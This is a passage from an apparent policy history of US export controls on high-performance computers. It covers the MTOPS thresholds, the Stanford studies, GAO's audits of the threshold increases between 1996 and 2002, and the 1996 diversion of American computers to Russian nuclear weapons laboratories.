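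Reinsch accepted most of this but thought it irrelevant, because a weapons program could meet many of its needs with four, five or perhaps ten computers and did not need a national industry that could compete with IBM. It could get American machines from a third country as easily as it could buy foreign ones. His staff had searched the internet and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering substantial numbers of computers, many above 2,000 MTOPS. He did not believe the United States could stop a well-funded weapons organization from secretly obtaining machines much below 10,000 MTOPS unless it also restricted sales to its closest allies.

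Reinsch responded to the lack of evidence by saying that the Stanford team had confidential company data it was not allowed to publish. More importantly, he said, the market had since confirmed the study's prediction. By his count, manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000. He brought a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that alone would be rated at well over 2,000 MTOPS.

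The export records in GAO's audit support him more strongly at the lower levels than at the higher ones. From January 1996 to September 1997, US companies exported 3,967 computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more:

| Rating when exported (MTOPS) | Computers |
|---|---|
| 2,000–2,999 | 2,310 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,060 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 268 |
| 7,000–9,999 | 157 |
| 10,000 and above | 172 |

More than 3,000 machines between 2,000 and 5,000 were exported in under two years, clearly enough to make that range difficult to track, according to the manufacturers' own estimates. The 268 machines between 5,000 and 7,000 were only just above the lowest of those estimates. However, these figures exclude sales within the United States and record each computer as it was at export, before any upgrades. They neither confirm nor refute the forecast that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by 1997.

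Sales after 1996 are also weak evidence for the decision to loosen controls, because the decision made many of those sales easier. Exports of these computers quadrupled between fiscal years 1996 and 1997, though GAO cautioned against attributing all of the growth to the rule. A large market shows that many machines were in circulation, but not that the government could never have restricted them. Reinsch's best answer was his point about allies. Tier 1 countries bought 72 percent of the machines, and foreign officials told GAO that their governments did not enforce American re-export rules on computers shipped without a license.

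Reinsch openly disagreed with GAO about which question to ask first. Johnson wanted officials to establish the security risk first, since computers that posed none would not need controls. Reinsch said that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered security. He did not deny that selling computers below 2,000 MTOPS could harm national security, but he thought analyzing the harm was an "arid discussion" when the government could do little to prevent it.

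Under the Stanford framework, each was right about a different part of the scale. Below the lower bound, a threat assessment can help the military prepare for what other countries will do, but it cannot make an export ban work. Officials need one above the lower bound to tell which applications are worth protecting and where the upper bound lies. The administration had some evidence for the lower bound and had used American applications as a stand-in for the upper bound.

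### The 1998 follow-up

By the time of the hearing, the Stanford team had repeated the exercise. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) tested the same three premises and again looked for a range of valid thresholds. It concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past."

This was partly because the lower bound had kept rising. A press release from the Bureau of Export Administration listed the changes the team had found: smaller, cheaper machines built from better microprocessors, faster connections between processors, designs easier to expand, and networks that could combine small computers to solve large problems. Buyers could find many new and used systems through mail order and independent distributors. The release also said the 1995 forecast had been correct,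 but it described the forecast as saying that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The original figure for 1997 was about 7,500 MTOPS, so the government was claiming success by a much easier standard.

The case for export controls had also weakened. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still found plenty of military applications for high-performance computers, but they struggled to find ones that strongly satisfied all three premises. The application had to be extremely important to national security, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the lack of a computer whose export could be controlled had to set that country back severely. Many applications met one or two of these conditions. A threshold based only on the first would have protected applications that no adversary was likely to attempt, or that an adversary could carry out on ordinary machines.

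The team suggested that officials could recover some control by rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach with added processors, instead of its performance when it left the factory. A two-processor machine that could expand to 18 would then count as an 18-processor machine. GAO cited the proposal as evidence that such computers were not inherently uncontrollable, and recommended that the government study it, along with physical modifications that would prevent upgrades. Rating machines this way would have removed the worry about secret upgrades, but it would also have required licenses for many small computers whose buyers never meant to expand them.

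GAO also noted that the follow-up, like the original study, was hindered because the executive branch had provided little information about which countries could use high-performance computers for which military purposes.

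## How much computing did nuclear weapons and other military work need?

GAO wanted officials to work out what countries of concern could do with faster computers. To do that, officials needed to know how much computing each kind of military work required. Most of this work has no fixed requirement, because the amount depends on how much detail the users want, how soon they need the results, and how good their data are.

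Weather forecasting, which armed forces rely on, is a simple example. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates the conditions at each point in short time steps. Halving the distance between points in every direction gives eight times as many points, and the program normally has to halve its time steps as well, so the work increases by a factor of 16. Suppose a computer rated at 1,000 MTOPS produces tomorrow's forecast in one hour. With the finer grid it would need 16 hours, and most of the warning time would be gone. A machine of 4,000 MTOPS would need four hours and one of 16,000 MTOPS would need one, assuming that speed rises in line with the rating. Any of these machines could count as the requirement. If the region has few weather stations, the finer grid may add little accuracy.

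A survey of users mostly shows which machines they already have, and that depends partly on money. According to GAO, the Clinton administration told Congress in July 1999 that users generally get the fastest machine their budget allows, and that their demand for computing tends to rise to whatever is available. American military programs had large budgets, so their machines were probably often more powerful than the work required.

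Goodman, Wolcott and Homer gave a similar warning about the inventory of military applications in their 1998 study, and GAO repeated the warning in a footnote. A program that ran on a machine with a certain rating would not necessarily run on every machine with a higher rating, and it might run on some with a lower rating. Even where the inventory listed no applications at some performance level, machines at that level might still be able to solve some version of a problem.

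### Nuclear weapons

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security directed the Energy and Defense departments to assess the risks of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the four-tier rule took effect. The Defense Department had not finished its study by September, partly because it waited until July for information from the Commerce Department.

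According to GAO's summary, the Energy Department concluded that the value of a high-performance computer to a nuclear program depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country has good, relevant data from nuclear tests. The consequences differed from country to country:

- A new nuclear state could probably produce only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design, for which personal computers were adequate.
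- India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had gained data from their underground tests in May 1998.
- China's program stood to gain the most, particularly if a ban stopped all nuclear testing.
- Russia stood to gain less because it had so much testing experience, but the computers could increase its confidence that its existing weapons were reliable.

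The benefit of more computing therefore depended on how much nuclear testing a country had done. A beginner could do little with it, a country with some test data could do much more, and one with a long testing record already had many of the answers from its tests. A country's position could also change suddenly. After India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in May 1998, the same computers were potentially more useful to them than before, although the export limits had not changed.

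Skeptics had questioned the link between supercomputers and nuclear weapons for years. In 1990 the computing consultant Jack Worlton published a technical report titled *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) cites Worlton's definition of a supercomputer as a machine built to run scientific calculations as fast as the technology of its time allows. Worlton also complained that people used the word so loosely that it had lost its meaning.

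His definition is relative, so a machine stops being a supercomputer when faster ones appear, even though it can still do every calculation it did before. The laboratory that developed the first atomic weapons had far less computing power than any machine the thresholds covered. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its wartime staff did some of their calculations on modified IBM punched-card accounting machines.

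Supporters of strict controls often worried about more than a first, crude bomb. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device, and that other governments might become complacent because they saw no test. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* describes the supercomputer as the most powerful tool known for designing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It adds that the United States physically tested nuclear and missile designs only after engineers had optimized them in simulations.

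This is good evidence that computers were valuable to American designers, but weaker evidence that other countries needed them. The United States had the fastest computers, so it used them before spending money on a test. A country with slower machines might accept a heavier or less efficient weapon, or test more often.

A test ban would remove the second of these alternatives, which is why the Energy Department singled out China. Before 1996, scientists at the department's laboratories and other officials had gathered information on how countries of concern could use high-performance computers to improve advanced weapons without tests. The Commerce Department told GAO that officials had not used this information when they revised the controls.

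In 1999, the United States itself was still learning how far simulation could replace nuclear testing, which it had stopped in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* quoted an analyst that year who said the weapons laboratories were modifying, improving and certifying warheads using only simulations. He thought it was still uncertain whether simulations alone were enough to design and test a new weapon.

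American experience also supports the Energy Department's emphasis on data. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Department, describes the US simulation program as the main tool for combining past test results, laboratory experiments and the expertise of weapons designers. Buying the same computers would not give another country those results, experiments or expertise. Even a country that has all of them may never have enough computing. In 2023 the National Academies were still calling for more detailed models and better predictions to maintain and replace parts of an aging American stockpile.

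Skeptics and supporters of the controls were therefore partly arguing about different weapons. Limits on supercomputers offered little protection against another country building its first bomb, but there was a stronger case for using them to hinder an established nuclear power from refining its weapons without testing.

Officials still had to choose a number, but the evidence supported concern about high-performance computers in general more than it supported any particular limit. GAO's summary of the Energy Department's findings gives an MTOPS range only for India and Pakistan, and no part of that range was above the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that Goodman and colleagues had judged uncontrollable in 1995. The summary gives no range for China, which stood to gain the most, although a House select committee later published its own estimates.

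### Aircraft, submarines, weather and codes

Conventional weapons accounted for a growing share of military computing. The designers of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, reportedly used a Cray computer rated at 958 MTOPS. That was almost five times the supercomputer threshold of 1991, but less than half the 2,000 MTOPS limit that the 1996 rule set for military buyers in Tier 3. Under that rule, a Chinese or Russian aircraft designer could have received an equally powerful machine without an individual license.

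The F-22 does not provide a single requirement for fighter design, however. Goodman and colleagues illustrate its design with a range of computing power, since different parts of the work made different demands. GAO's examples from the 1998 study show how widely the machines varied for similar kinds of work:

| Computer used (MTOPS) | Military work |
|---|---|
| 4,000–6,000 | Design of the planned Joint Strike Fighter; sensors that detect submarines by means other than sound; advanced processing of radar images |
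| 8,000–9,000 | Modeling the seabed in shallow water for submarine design; some radar imaging; methods for spotting and tracking targets from ships by their heat |
| 10,000–12,000 | Global and regional weather work; image processing; simulations of moderate numbers of particles |
| 15,500–17,500 | Modeling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions |
| 20,000–22,000 | Weather forecasting; effects of blasts on underground structures; advanced aircraft design |

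Aircraft design appears in three of the five rows, and the F-22 would belong well below the first. Ratings for aircraft work differ by a factor of about 23 between the F-22's Cray and the most powerful machine in the table. Weather work and radar imaging each appear twice. A threshold of 15,000 MTOPS therefore could not have protected all aircraft design or weather forecasting, but at most could have made some of the more detailed work harder.

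Work with a strict deadline comes closest to having a true minimum computing requirement. The applications that Goodman and colleagues grouped at about 10,000 MTOPS included defending ships against cruise missiles and producing weather forecasts precise and long-range enough for operational use. Even for this work, a military can accept a less precise answer.

Codebreaking is especially hard to place on the MTOPS scale. One method is to try every possible key, and this work can be divided almost perfectly among separate machines. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a search finds the right one after trying half of them on average. If each attempt took 100 operations, a computer completing 10,000 million operations per second would need about 11 years, and a hundred such computers would need about six weeks. Each additional bit doubles the work. This kind of attack depends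 on the total computing available and the time allowed, while the export limits applied to the speed of each machine. Other codebreaking methods are harder to divide among machines, so a fast single machine can still be valuable.

### The inventory of 172 applications

The 1998 study contained the most detailed public list of military computing available to officials. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000.

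These numbers became important in August 2000, when the President raised the Tier 3 limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS. His report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications. Seventeen could run on machines of up to 21,000 MTOPS, and the report placed the other five at unspecified levels between 1,000 and 115,000. The Defense Department officials responsible for this part took their information from the 1998 study but covered only three of its ten categories. They told GAO that their agency lacked the resources for an independent review.

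The inventory is not a reliable count of the military applications other countries gained from the higher limit, although it appears to show that the limit released the computing power for 47 more. GAO was still right that the President's report should have discussed those 47, because the law required it to address all potential military uses.

A program that American engineers ran on a 25,000 MTOPS machine might also have worked on a 15,000 MTOPS machine, with a longer wait or less detail. If so, the old limit already allowed the export of a computer that could run it. A program listed at 30,000 MTOPS might have worked adequately at 27,000, so raising the limit would have allowed the export of a computer that could run it, even though the program was not among the 47. Without a minimum for each application, nobody could tell which error was larger.

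The totals also give little reason to prefer a threshold of 20,000 MTOPS to one of 28,000. The other 125 applications, nearly three-quarters of the 172, had run on machines below 20,000 MTOPS. The band from 20,000 to 28,000 covered 29 percent of the range from zero to 28,000 and contained 27 percent of the applications, roughly what an even spread would produce. The Stanford framework works best when applications fall into groups with gaps between them. The individual entries may have formed such groups, but the totals do not show any.

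Where programs did cluster at similar performance levels, the clusters may have partly reflected which computers were on sale. If several military laboratories bought the same model, their programs would cluster at its performance rating regardless of how much computing they needed. Goodman and colleagues had reduced this problem in 1995 by asking users for the minimum performance their programs needed.

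A count also gives every application equal weight. A program that helped a navy find enemy submarines would matter more than one that slightly improved a component, but each would add one to the total. The programs were also all American, so they are uncertain evidence of what other countries would do.

The President's report of August 2000 said that most countries in Tiers 2 and 3 had little or no experience in many of these fields and were unlikely to divert computers to them successfully. It also acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise for some military applications, such as developing submarines and advanced aircraft. It did not mention India, where GAO had identified organizations that used high-performance computing for military purposes. The claim about most countries was plausible, but the controls existed mainly because of the few exceptions.

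### Useful or indispensable?

The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about how much computers mattered to military work. The Commerce Department told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It said that many military applications ran satisfactorily on machines too common to control, that computing power was a secondary consideration for many of them, and that computers alone would not improve a country's military industry. When GAO asked for the research behind these claims, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study.

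The Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction. The department said elsewhere that simulation had reduced the cost of deploying systems and made complex weapons more effective. Simulation also let engineers in the United States build fewer expensive prototypes.

Both positions could be largely true, although GAO considered them inconsistent and they suggested different policies, because computers can be very useful without being indispensable. If computers save the United States money on prototypes, a country without them may be able to build more prototypes instead. This would take more money and time, and the weapon might be worse, but the country might still get it.

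Supporters of controls could accept this and argue that delay was worth having. Goodman and colleagues themselves thought the United States benefited when potential adversaries had to spend more effort, money and time acquiring technology. Suppose an aircraft project needs 1,000 simulations, run one after another, and each takes 10 hours on a 7,000 MTOPS machine. The project would take about 14 months. On a 2,000 MTOPS machine, each simulation would take 35 hours and the project four years, if actual speed matched the ratings.

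The delay depends on whether the simulations have to run in sequence. If engineers can prepare all the cases in advance, they can divide them among four 2,000 MTOPS machines and finish in a year, sooner than with the single fast machine. If each case depends on the results of the last, the additional machines do not help. The same threshold could therefore delay one project by almost three years and another not at all, and the inventory did not record which applications had to run their simulations in sequence.

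The first of the three premises behind the controls, that some vital problems require high-performance computers, therefore depended on further assumptions. Goodman and colleagues stated two of them in 1995, that calculating speed was the most important feature of a computer for these problems and that a single rating such as CTP measured it well enough. The Energy Department's findings suggest a third, that a lack of speed was what limited the program as a whole. This was not true for a new nuclear state, but was more likely to be true for an established one that could no longer conduct nuclear tests.

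By July 1999 the administration had given up looking for a safe level. It told Congress that computers of every speed, including those below the existing limits, had uses in nearly all military applications, and that no limit could separate machines with significant military uses from those without them. GAO notes that the limits announced that month were not based on a finding that the computers were harmless. The administration said it would have wanted to control them if they had been less widely available.

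## How were the thresholds raised, and on what grounds?

The Clinton administration had given up on finding a militarily harmless speed, so it had to justify each threshold by what the government could still control. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush announced five increases in the limit for China, Russia and the rest of Tier 3. For the best-documented increases, officials relied mainly on what manufacturers expected to be selling a few months later.

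### Four levels in MTOPS

Accounts of the controls often confuse four different numbers:

- The supercomputer definition determined, until January 1996, which machines could leave the country only under special security conditions.
- The license level was the rating above which an exporter needed an individual license.
- The notification level, which Congress created in November 1997, applied only to Tier 3. A company selling a machine rated between this level and the license level had to tell the Commerce Department first. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the company needed a license after all.
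- The control-list level was the rating at which the main national security controls on computers began. Between this level and the license level, an exporter could use a license exception but had to meet its conditions. Below it, most sales needed neither a license nor an exception.

McLoughlin and Fergusson write that from 2002 companies could use a license exception to ship computers of 12,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. But the 12,000 figure comes from a separate rule on microprocessors sold by themselves, which the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) published that March.

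The table gives the supercomputer definition, license levels and notification level, in MTOPS, on each date one of them changed. The year for the 195 MTOPS figure comes from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The other dates come from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which often published a rule weeks after the President announced it.

| In force from | Supercomputer definition | License level, Tier 2 | License level, Tier 3 civilian | License level, Tier 3 military | Notification level, Tier 3 |
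|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – | – | – |
| February 24, 1994 | 1,500 | – | – | – | – |
| January 22, 1996 | Abolished | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| November 18, 1997 (law enacted) | – | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| August 3, 1999 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| January 23, 2000 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| March 10, 2000 | – | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
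| August 14, 2000 | – | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| October 13, 2000 | – | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| January 19, 2001 | – | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500 |
| February 26, 2001 | – | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| March 20, 2001 | – | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 3, 2002 | – | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 2,000 MTOPS figure came into force in 1996, as the limit for military buyers in Tier 3. Some histories give it as the supercomputer definition of 1993 or 1994, but the Bureau of Export Administration was still seeking that figure in February 1994.

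The notification level lagged behind the license level because Congress had imposed a waiting period on changes to it. As a result, the notification level of 28,000 lasted 22 days. From March 20, 2001, the two levels were the same, so no sale required notification alone.

Officials also loosened the controls by moving countries between tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland into Tier 1, which removed the 10,000 MTOPS limit for Hungarian buyers. The bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) moved Romania from Tier 3 to Tier 2. In January 2001 the government merged all of Tier 2 into Tier 1, and Lithuania and Latvia later moved directly from Tier 3 to Tier 1. Tier 4 was the exception, with a control level still at 6 MTOPS according to the Commerce Department's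 *High Performance Computers* (2002).

### How fast the levels rose

The level rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of 974, or 9.9 doublings. Over the ten years from 1992 to 2002, it doubled about once a year. GAO describes the same rise as nearly a thousandfold in eight years, because 195 remained in force until early 1994. On that count, the level doubled every ten months, or a little less.

These rates are only rough, because 195 was a supercomputer definition and 190,000 was a license level for one group of countries. The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 allows a fairer comparison. It rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a factor of 27, between January 1996 and March 2002, which is one doubling every 15 months on average. But it stayed at 7,000 until August 1999, then doubled about every six and a half months over the next 31 months.

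The limit for military buyers rose even faster. It stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for four years and then increased 95-fold in just over two.

Part of the rise made up for earlier delays in raising the limit. By the 1995 forecast by Goodman and colleagues, the limit of 7,000 was out of date for about two years, and even the 12,300 of August 1999 was probably too low. The limit of 20,000 in March 2000 would have closed the gap, so catching up does not explain why the limit rose another 9.5-fold in the next two years.

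### Aiming six months ahead

In January 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration based the 7,000 MTOPS limit on a two-year market forecast. It wanted a policy that would remain effective for 18 to 24 months, but the limit lasted almost twice as long. On July 1, 1999, the Clinton administration promised to review its policy every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2000).

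According to GAO, officials based the following year's limit of 28,000 MTOPS on companies' forecasts of which mass-market processors they would produce within six months. In August 2000 the fastest such processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and one rated at 6,100 was due that fall. An eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS was expected to be widely available in early 2001. Companies projected that they would make tens of thousands of their chips and systems a month, and Commerce officials believed that products made in such numbers would be uncontrollable, so they set the limit slightly above the eight-processor machine.

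*High Performance Computers* states the principle behind this choice, that a threshold should be "just above" what buyers who pose a risk can get from suppliers outside the United States. In the Stanford framework's terms, officials had kept the lower bound, set by the most powerful machines they could not control, and dropped the upper bound, set by the needs of important military applications.

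A limit chosen in this way could not last long. The eight-processor machine was rated at 26,000 MTOPS, or 3,250 per processor, so its chips were much slower than the ones due that fall. Eight of the new chips would have had a combined rating of about 48,000 MTOPS, so a company that put them in the same kind of computer would immediately have needed a license to sell it in Tier 3.

The method also required officials to decide how many processors an ordinary computer has. In 2000 they used a machine with eight processors, and for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS they used a server with 32. The rating per processor rose from 3,250 to about 5,900 MTOPS, a factor of 1.8, while the number of processors quadrupled. Faster chips therefore explain less of the increase than the decision to treat a much larger machine as a mass-market product.

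Goodman and colleagues thought a new machine usually needed two years to become uncontrollable, but officials had also stopped allowing for that delay. The forecasts of 2000 and 2001 concerned machines not yet on sale, and officials treated these machines as uncontrollable as soon as they became widely available, or even earlier.

The best defense of this shortcut is that buyers could assemble computers from parts. The Bureau of Export Administration used this argument in October 2000, when it abolished the separate limit for military buyers. It explained that the two limits had reflected a judgment that four-processor and eight-processor machines differed in availability and in how easily a buyer could assemble or upgrade them. The agencies now believed that this difference had disappeared, because processors, circuit boards and operating systems were available worldwide. The military limit,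 which appeared to depend on who was buying, had therefore come to depend on how hard the machine was to build. Exporters still needed a license to sell a computer of any speed for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work.

The increase to 85,000 MTOPS came three months later. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites clusters of personal computers as part of the reason. It does not explain how the figure was chosen, but 85,000 was somewhat above the 70,000 MTOPS that GAO had reported for clusters a month before.

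### GAO's audits of 2000 and 2001

The 1997 law required the President to justify each change in a report to Congress. The report had to cover the extent to which other countries could supply computers between the old and new thresholds, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO audited the reports of February and August 2000 and found both inadequate.

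The August report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses and made only general points about national security. It said that most countries were unlikely to divert the computers, that military projects require more than hardware, and that the United States needed to keep its lead in making processors and computers. None of these points addressed what a particular country could do with a particular machine, and the last is a reason to sell computers regardless of the harm they might do.

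GAO also criticized the administration for telling Congress that clusters were becoming cheaper and more common without saying that some already exceeded the new limits. That fact would have supported the argument that the limits were too low, and it would have shown that licensing individual machines was no longer an effective way to restrict computing power.

The agencies mostly accepted these criticisms but disagreed about what to do next. GAO wanted a panel of experts to study alternatives and the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures the United States might need. The Energy Department supported the panel. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying similar questions, but neither provided documents describing the work when GAO asked for them.

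In March 2001 GAO told Congress that the increase to 85,000 MTOPS was not adequately justified either. It had interviewed officials at IBM, Sun Microsystems and two national laboratories, as well as the computer scientist responsible for the Top500 list. The administration had by then concluded that the government could no longer control exports of computer hardware, and had proposed to relax the controls further. GAO replied that officials had not properly assessed other forms of control. It also warned that the proposal would end an annual report on who was using the exported computers, and that this report could help investigators notice patterns of sales to weapons programs.

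### The 32-processor server

The last increase in the MTOPS limit began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher limit. According to GAO, industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The representatives also said that China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit did not rise. In a report sent to Congress on December 28, the administration named ten companies and predicted that these servers would soon be widely available. The Federal Register (2002) gives the "widespread availability of computers" as the reason for the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS.

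GAO contacted all ten companies. By May 2002 only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Representatives of other companies said they would not introduce one that year or had no plans to make one at all, because there was neither enough software nor a market for such a powerful machine. A market research firm found that nobody had shipped one in the first three months of 2002. IT World Canada noted that Hewlett-Packard, the biggest supporter of Itanium, had not yet released a server with more than 16 of the chips. (One of the coalition's two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys.)

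The warning about foreign competition was also poorly supported. Five of the ten companies were based in France, Germany or Japan, and none of them made the server. Japan, the other leading exporter of high-performance computers, had sold no machines of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001, according to the Defense Department. American companies applied for only 16 licenses that year for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved 15, including six for sales to China. GAO concluded that losing such sales would not materially hurt American manufacturers. These figures show that the old limit was blocking very few sales, although licensing let the government attach conditions to those it approved.

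The Commerce Department could have tested the industry's forecast with a formal study of foreign availability, but did not. Officials told GAO this was because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. The department was stricter with makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment when they asked for looser controls, rejecting their case even after they had shown that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations.

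The administration also left findings by its own agencies out of its December report. In April 2001 the Energy Department had told Congress that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The same year, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that countries developing weapons of mass destruction could use fast computers to replace some factory work and live tests, which would make their programs harder to detect. The December report said that the computers would be of little value to countries without the necessary knowledge and experience. GAO pointed out that this argument did not apply to Russia or China, which the administration had credited with such expertise in 2000.

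### How the agencies defended the increase

Secretary of Commerce Donald Evans replied that the administration had conducted a thorough review and consulted the intelligence agencies, an industry advisory panel and other governments. His department admitted that the market for the new servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated." But it said that the argument had never depended on one type of server, and that Intel's new processor, together with equipment for linking computers into clusters, was spreading high performance around the world. The department also quoted GAO's December 2000 finding that the controls on individual machines were ineffective.

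That quotation was a strong point against the auditors, who were now objecting to relaxing controls they had called ineffective. GAO answered that clusters sacrificed speed and were difficult to operate, and that the higher limit would spare countries of concern both problems. GAO's two positions are compatible, because controls that fail to stop a determined buyer can still make that buyer's work harder. GAO's stronger argument was that the administration had not based the increase on clusters. The December report had said only that officials would assess the effect of clusters later.

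The State Department agreed that the justification had gaps but thought the conclusion was correct. It said weapons designers could do nearly all their work on uncontrolled computers, perhaps a little more slowly. The Defense Department did not dispute the findings and said it was reviewing the controls.

Computers rated at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, and much of the disagreement was over what this figure meant. GAO took it as evidence that the new limit released machines of great military value and that officials should have assessed the harm. The State Department thought the auditors had not considered what the figure implied for any further controls. If only 2 percent of military computing needed machines above the limit, requiring licenses for those machines could protect very little. Neither side could say how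 much of the 98 percent required a computer above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, which Congress needed to know to judge the change. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the level on the market and on its view of what it could control, not on military applications.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the United States had acted alone. GAO said the United States had raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept theirs at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. The Commerce Department replied that the American threshold was still 28,000 and that 190,000 was the ceiling of a license exception. The 28,000 figure was the control-list level, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) had just raised from 6,500 to the level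 all the members had agreed on. But an American company could still ship a 150,000 MTOPS computer to China without an individual license. The Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged that the United States had historically required a license for everything on Wassenaar's most sensitive list, which began at 150,000 MTOPS for computers.

According to the State Department, acting first could make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. Other members complained more about how the United States had acted than about the direction it had taken. According to the Commerce Department, most of them wanted to remove computer hardware from the common list, and the European Union had proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit in December 2001. The United States refused, partly because US law required it to use MTOPS, and urged the others to adopt a limit of 190,000. They agreed in December 2002.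 A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) that the American control-list level was now 190,000 as well. This was the last increase before the government replaced the measure in 2006.

### The end of the limit on microprocessors

The government also set limits for the chips inside these machines, which computer makers could buy separately. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries of national security concern from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS per chip. That limit lasted until January 14, 2003, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003) removed the license requirement for most destinations, following an agreement among the Wassenaar members.

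The bureau explained that manufacturers produced these chips in very large volumes and sold them through many channels for personal computers, mobile phones and other civilian products. The chips were also useful in a wide range of weapons, but their performance was rising so quickly that officials had to keep adjusting the limit to avoid spending scarce resources on mass-market goods.

The rule kept the license requirement for states the US listed as supporters of terrorism. It also required a license for chips of 6,500 MTOPS or more if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that they were for a military use or a military buyer in a country of national security concern. The bureau could also impose this requirement by informing the exporter of such a risk. Officials would normally refuse the license, and there were no exceptions to the requirement. The threshold now only identified which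 chips the rule covered, and whether a sale needed a license depended on what the exporter knew about the customer.

This made the rules stricter for some parts than for the computers that contained them. As written, they required a license to sell the Chinese army a single 6,500 MTOPS chip. But under the license exception, a company could sell it a complete computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license, as long as the buyer was not involved in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs.

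## Why did Congress resist, and what did it write into law?

Soon after the January 1996 rule took effect, American computers reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. Congress responded with a law, enacted in November 1997, that created the notification level, required the President's reports to Congress, and made officials inspect exported computers in person.

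### The diverted computers

On January 13, 1997, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told a press conference that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that Russia claimed to have four Silicon Graphics servers, which went to the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory, and an IBM system, which went to Arzamas-16. In October 1996, the Commerce Department had refused to let IBM and a Hewlett-Packard subsidiary sell Russia similar machines.

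Silicon Graphics had sold its four servers for $650,000 without a license. The buyer said it would use them to model water pollution from radioactive substances, and the company checked that the buyer was not on the government's list of banned customers. Silicon Graphics said it had complied with the law. A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that exporters have to know their customers and that the company should have called if it was unsure. In January 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felony charges and would pay a $1 million criminal fine. The company also paid $182,000 to settle civil charges over these and other exports.

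The IBM sale was more deliberate. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), from a US government news service, reprints the Justice Department's account:

- In early 1995 IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16, which it knew was responsible for research on nuclear explosives.
- In February 1996 IBM applied for a US license to sell the laboratory one computer, which it planned to ship from Germany. In May the German government told IBM that it would not approve the export.
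- At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, a Russian company affiliated with the laboratory's purchasing agent. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers, with high-speed switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million. It knew they were going to Arzamas-16.
- The computers traveled by truck from the Netherlands in early October. In the middle of that month, the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the license for the original machine.
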